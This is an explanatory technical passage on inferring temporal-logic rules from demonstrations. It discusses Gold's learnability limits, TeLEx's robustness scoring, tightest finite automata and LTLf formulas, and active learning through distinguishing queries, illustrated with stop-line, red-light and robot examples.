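To infer which shortcuts are forbidden, a learner must know what the expert wants to minimise or earn, but often it has only the recordings. The rule "anything is allowed" fits every set of good examples. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, point out that this rule is also very simple, so a learner that prefers simple rules will choose it. The rule "only the recorded behaviour is allowed" fits the examples equally well. The learner needs a further assumption to choose a rule between these extremes.

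### What good examples can and cannot show

In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied learners that receive good examples one at a time and may revise their rule after each. A learner succeeds if its rule eventually becomes correct and then never changes. Roy and colleagues report that Gold showed good examples alone aren't enough for a learner to succeed on families of rules as rich as finite automata or temporal-logic formulas.

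Suppose the possible rules are "at most $n$ taps on the brake", for every whole number $n$, and "any number of taps". A learner sees approaches with one tap until it settles on "at most one", then also sees approaches with two taps until it settles on "at most two", and so on. Every number of taps eventually appears, so the correct rule is "any number", but the learner never stops changing its guess. A learner that guesses "any number" early avoids this problem, but it fails if the real limit is three, because no good example can contradict a rule that is too loose.

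*TeLEx*, by Jha, Tiwari and colleagues, cites results by Horning (1969) and Angluin (1988) showing that a learner identifies the correct rule with probability one if the good examples are drawn at random from a suitable distribution. The absence of a behaviour is then evidence that the rule forbids it. If drivers are allowed to tap more than five times and do so on one approach in twenty, the chance of seeing no such approach in 200 recordings is about 1 in 29,000. But this inference requires some idea of how often a permitted behaviour occurs, and a careful expert may never do some things that are acceptable.

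Other families of rules are easier to learn because they always have a tightest version. If two boxes both contain all the good examples, their overlap is also a box that contains them, so there is a smallest box around the examples. If the correct rule is a box too, it contains the smallest one. A learner that chooses the smallest box therefore never accepts bad behaviour, and its only mistakes are rejecting some good behaviours.

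The same holds for rules that join yes-or-no conditions with "and". Valiant proved in 1984 that good examples are enough to learn such rules approximately, as Jha and colleagues note. The learner can start with every condition it can express and delete each one that a good example violates. But it will keep accidental conditions, like the earlier one that cars must be blue.

With many measured quantities, the smallest box around the good examples can reject nearly all new acceptable drives. If the examples are spread evenly over the acceptable range of each quantity, independently of the others, then with 99 examples the smallest range that fits covers 98% of the true range on average. For the 232 quantities in the crosswalk data of Liu and colleagues, the box would then accept only $0.98^{232}$, or about 0.9%, of new acceptable drives. With 10,000 examples it would accept about 95%. Real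 speeds change gradually from one moment to the next, so the quantities are far from independent and the actual acceptance rates would be higher.

When rules can contain "or", there may be no single tightest rule that fits the good examples. Suppose a rule can combine at most two ranges, and the recorded cars stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres before the line. "From 1 to 2, or exactly 3" fits, and so does "exactly 1, or from 2 to 3". Neither is tighter, because each allows distances that the other forbids. The only distances both allow are exactly 1, 2 and 3 metres, and two ranges can't describe three separate points.

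### Formulas that the demonstrations only just satisfy

Jha and colleagues built TeLEx, a tool that fits Signal Temporal Logic formulas to good examples. A person supplies a template with unknown numbers, such as "the car stops at most $\alpha$ metres before the line", and the tool finds the numbers.

Choosing the numbers that give the highest robustness would pick the loosest formula that the template permits. For example, a signal that always stays above 0 stays above −100 by a much wider margin. Minimizing the absolute value of the robustness instead would make gradient methods unreliable, because the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, and it may pick a formula that the examples narrowly violate.

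Jha and colleagues therefore replace the margin $r$ by which an example satisfies a comparison with the score

$$P(r)=\frac{1}{r+e^{-\beta r}}-e^{-r}$$

The score is negative when the example violates the comparison and zero at the threshold. It peaks when the example satisfies the comparison by a small margin, then falls towards zero as the margin grows. A larger $\beta$ makes the peak sharper and moves it closer to the threshold.

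Suppose five careful drivers stop 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 metres before the line. The margin of each driver is $\alpha$ minus the stopping distance, and the score of the rule is the lowest of the five drivers' scores. With $\beta = 10$:

| Limit $\alpha$ (metres) | Smallest margin | Score of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | −0.1 | −0.72 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.033 | 0.033 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 40 | 37 | 0.03 |

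The best limit is about 3.03 metres, and with $\beta = 100$ it is about 3.003 metres. TeLEx finds a limit on this side without any bad examples, whereas the rule in the earlier stop-line example had none until the policy had stopped 40 metres early.

Time windows need a similar adjustment. A condition that must always hold is stricter over a longer window, while a condition that must hold at some point is stricter over a shorter one. TeLEx multiplies the score by a factor that favours long windows in the first case and short ones in the second. A person still has to decide how much a stricter window should count relative to a tighter threshold.

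In a test on an artificial signal, TeLEx found up to 24 thresholds at once, all close to the signal. Because the score is smooth, gradient methods could find them 30 to 100 times faster than a search without gradients. Jha and colleagues also applied a template that limits speed in turns to a 221-second recording of a real car, and learned that the speed stays at or below 22.01 whenever the steering angle exceeds 0.2 in either direction.

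That number comes from the fastest turn in the recording, which isn't necessarily the fastest acceptable turn. A better driver might take a turn faster, and one reckless turn in the data would have raised the limit. In another test, two simulated guards moved towards whichever intruder was closest, and TeLEx learned that they always stay at least 4.998 units apart. This distance was a by-product of how the guards chose their targets, and nobody had programmed them to keep it. Good examples alone can't show whether such a regularity is a requirement.

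TeLEx also cannot learn a constraint that its template leaves out. Liu and colleagues' robot formula omitted the obstacle, and TeLEx would have set a minimum distance from the obstacle only if someone had included that distance in the template.

Even with the right template, many formulas can be equally tight. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Learning temporal logic formulas from suboptimal demonstrations*, ran TeLEx on a small problem in which a robot must pass through a box-shaped region on its way to a goal. Repeated runs gave different boxes, and the demonstration only just satisfied each one. Their own method recovered the right box because it used the fact that the robot was minimising its path length, and so would leave the straight line to the goal only as far as the box required. This is one toy problem, chosen by the developers of the competing method, and TeLEx didn't have the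 path-length information.

Knowing the cost function isn't always enough to learn the rule either. In another simulation by Chou and colleagues, a robot has to visit a mug, then a coffee machine and then a goal. From one demonstration, their method learned that the mug comes before the coffee machine, but not that the coffee machine comes before the goal, because the optimal route followed that order even without the rule. The method learned the missing condition after a second demonstration on a different floor plan, where the robot had to double back to the coffee machine before going to the goal.

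### The tightest rule of a given size

Roy and colleagues limit the size of the rule. Among the rules within that limit that accept all the good examples, they look for one where no other accepts strictly less. Without the limit, the tightest rule would just list the recordings. The method doesn't need a template or a cost function. Avellaneda and Petrenko had proposed it in 2018 for finite automata.

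Suppose cars always arrive at a red light. Each recording has one "wait" for every ten seconds the car stands still, followed by "go". The three recordings have one, two and three waits. A car drives correctly if it waits at least once and then goes. The table gives one tightest rule for each of four limits on the automaton's size, meaning its number of states.

| States allowed | A tightest rule | Mistake |
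|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything | Accepts every fault |
| 3 | Any number of waits, including none, then go | Accepts running the light |
| 4 | At least one wait, then go | None |
| 6 | One, two or three waits, then go | Rejects a fourth wait |

A rule with one state too few can permit running the light, while two extra states can make it forbid a driver from waiting 40 seconds. The recordings don't show how many states to allow.

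To find such an automaton, Roy and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Start with the automaton that accepts everything.
2. Look for another one within the size limit that accepts all the good examples and strictly less than the current one.
3. If there is one, make it the current automaton and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

They translate the second step into a large logic problem for a standard solver. This is practical because, if one automaton with $n$ states accepts a strict subset of the sequences accepted by another of the same size, some sequence of at most $n^2$ events is accepted by only one of them. In tests on 28 random automata, the method needed about a seventh as many rounds as Avellaneda and Petrenko's but took about as long overall.

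They also learn formulas in linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), which has "always" and "eventually" like STL but describes events that either happen or don't. Comparing two such formulas can require sequences of up to $2^{2^{n+1}}$ events, so this algorithm relies partly on negative examples that it generates itself. When a new candidate accepts a sequence that the current formula rejects, the algorithm excludes the candidate by treating that sequence as a negative example, even though nobody has judged it to be bad. (The paper's pseudocode mistakenly swaps the two formulas.) The search can only tighten the formula, so it never reconsiders a sequence it has rejected.

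In an experiment with 12 common types of formula, Roy and colleagues generated 10,000 good sequences from each. Only 5 of the 12 learned formulas were at least as strict as the true one, and only 3 were when the algorithm relied entirely on generated negative examples. The other formulas accepted something that the true rule forbids, despite an explicit search for tight formulas.

This may be partly because the main algorithm compared formulas only on sequences of up to 8 events. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut removes the guarantee of finding the tightest formula. Two of the true formulas were also larger than the size limit, so no search within it could have returned them as written. And since several formulas can be tightest without any of them containing another, even a perfect search might return the wrong one.

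In principle, a size limit removes Gold's obstacle because it leaves only finitely many rules. If the correct rule is among them, and the good examples eventually contradict every rule that forbids permitted behaviour, the correct rule is the tightest one left. TeLEx depends on such examples too, since a limit fitted to drivers who never use the whole permitted range will be too low. Both methods therefore need demonstrations that reach the limits of what is allowed, which a cautious expert rarely provides.

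### Asking about behaviour on which two rules disagree

A teacher who can judge behaviour nobody has recorded removes this dependence on the expert's habits. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) ask the teacher only whether a given sequence of events is acceptable. Their learner lists all LTLf formulas up to a certain size, starting with the smallest, and keeps those that agree with every label so far. It takes one of these as its current guess and compares it with another. If it finds a sequence that one formula accepts and the other rejects, it queries the teacher about that sequence. The answer eliminates one of them, along with every other formula that misclassifies the sequence. If no such sequence exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops the second without a query.

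In the red-light example, two answers from the teacher are enough to identify the correct rule among the four. The three-state and four-state rules disagree about a car that goes without waiting. The teacher says this is bad, which eliminates the three-state rule and "anything". The four-state and six-state rules disagree about a car that waits four times. The teacher says this is acceptable, which eliminates the six-state rule and leaves the four-state rule.

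In an example by Roy and Huang, a robot has to deliver each object it picks up before it picks up another. At one point, the learner's guess required only that a delivery follow every pickup, and the rival candidate was the correct rule. To choose between them, the learner asked the simulated teacher to label a run in which the robot picks up twice and then delivers once. The teacher rejected it, so the correct rule became the new guess. The learner needed 16 labels in total when given a hint in words that a delivery should follow a pickup, and 20 without the hint.

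### How many answers the learner needs

Every answer eliminates at least one possible meaning, so with $N$ different meanings the learner needs at most $N-1$ answers after its initial sample. The earlier family of rules, each accepting one behaviour or none, can require this many because each "not acceptable" eliminates only one rule. Usually an answer eliminates far more. If every answer halved the candidates, 23 answers would be enough for five million formulas.

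Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 formulas. For 20 of them, it could request labels for any sequence of events. For the other 16, it could request labels only for sequences that were possible in one of four small simulated worlds, such as an office or a taxi grid. Each run began with ten labelled sequences chosen at random. When the learner compared its current formula with every remaining candidate, it found a formula with the right meaning in every run. Beyond the initial ten labels, it needed an average of 6.2 for the 20 unrestricted formulas and 2.5 for the 16 restricted ones. The largest formulas averaged 20.9 labels in total, even with up to 5.1 million candidates to consider.

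Stopping early was much less reliable. One version of the learner stopped when its three highest-ranked rival formulas left it with nothing to ask about. It found the right meaning in 64 to 100 of 100 runs in the first group and in 40 to 64 of 80 in the simulated worlds, depending on how it ranked the rivals. The top three were often other ways of writing the current guess, while formulas with a different meaning were still on the list.

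Random tests rarely exposed these failures in the simulated worlds. If a formula agrees with the teacher on 60 randomly drawn sequences, one can be 95% confident that it is wrong on at most 5% of sequences from the same source. But 60 tests caught only 3 of the 135 wrong formulas, and 300 tests caught 21. The formulas that passed were wrong on at most an estimated 0.2% of random sequences. A policy trained to satisfy such a formula could still end up in those rare cases.

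A formula learned in one simulated world may also be wrong in another. In the taxi world, "reach the destination" is equivalent to "pick up the passenger, then reach the destination", because the taxi can't complete a delivery without a pickup. No example from that world can distinguish the two formulas, so the learner has nothing to ask about and may return the shorter one. That formula would be too loose in a world where an empty taxi could register a delivery.

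When the learner used correct hints to narrow its search, it needed up to 16% fewer labels. With incorrect hints, it found the right meaning in only 54% to 74% of runs, because it searched the wrong set of formulas and stopped when one of them fitted. Using the hints only to decide which rival formulas to compare first was safe even when the hints were wrong.

The method also needs a size limit, and in the experiments this was always one more than the size of the correct formula. Time and memory use grow quickly as the limit rises. For one formula of size 7, raising the limit from 8 to 9 meant generating 31.4 million candidates, which took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

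### What a person's answer adds

The adversarial loop of Liu and colleagues takes no human time, but it labels everything the policy does as negative, so it can never identify new behaviour as acceptable. If the policy waited four times at the red light, the loop would label this as negative and move the learner towards the six-state rule.

The difference also shows up with measured quantities, which LTLf doesn't handle. In the stop-line example, suppose that stopping up to 5 metres before the line is acceptable, though no recorded driver stopped more than 3 metres before it. Given a bad example at 40 metres, a learner can repeatedly have the teacher label the midpoint of the uncertain range. The teacher would label stops at 21.5, 12.25, 7.63 and 5.31 metres as bad, then stops at 4.16 and 4.73 metres as acceptable.

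| Method | Learned limit (correct: 5 m) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| TeLEx | 3.03 m | Rejects many acceptable stops |
| Labelling the policy's stops negative | 6.375 m | Accepts some early stops |
| Six questions to a teacher | Between 4.73 and 5.31 m | Little room for error either way |

Unlike the queries about top-rated images that Singh and colleagues used, questions about behaviour on which two rules disagree can reveal both behaviour that a rule wrongly rejects and behaviour it wrongly accepts. But some of these questions may concern behaviour that no policy would produce, so the answers improve the rule without improving the policy.

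People may also answer wrongly, but Roy and Huang's teacher was a program that always gave the right label. Their learner permanently discards every formula that conflicts with an answer, so one wrong label eliminates the correct formula. If a person mislabels 2% of sequences, the chance of at least one mistake in 16 labels is about 28%. Asking again about important sequences would reduce the risk but take more of the person's time. Roy and Huang leave noisy labels and a study with human users to future work.
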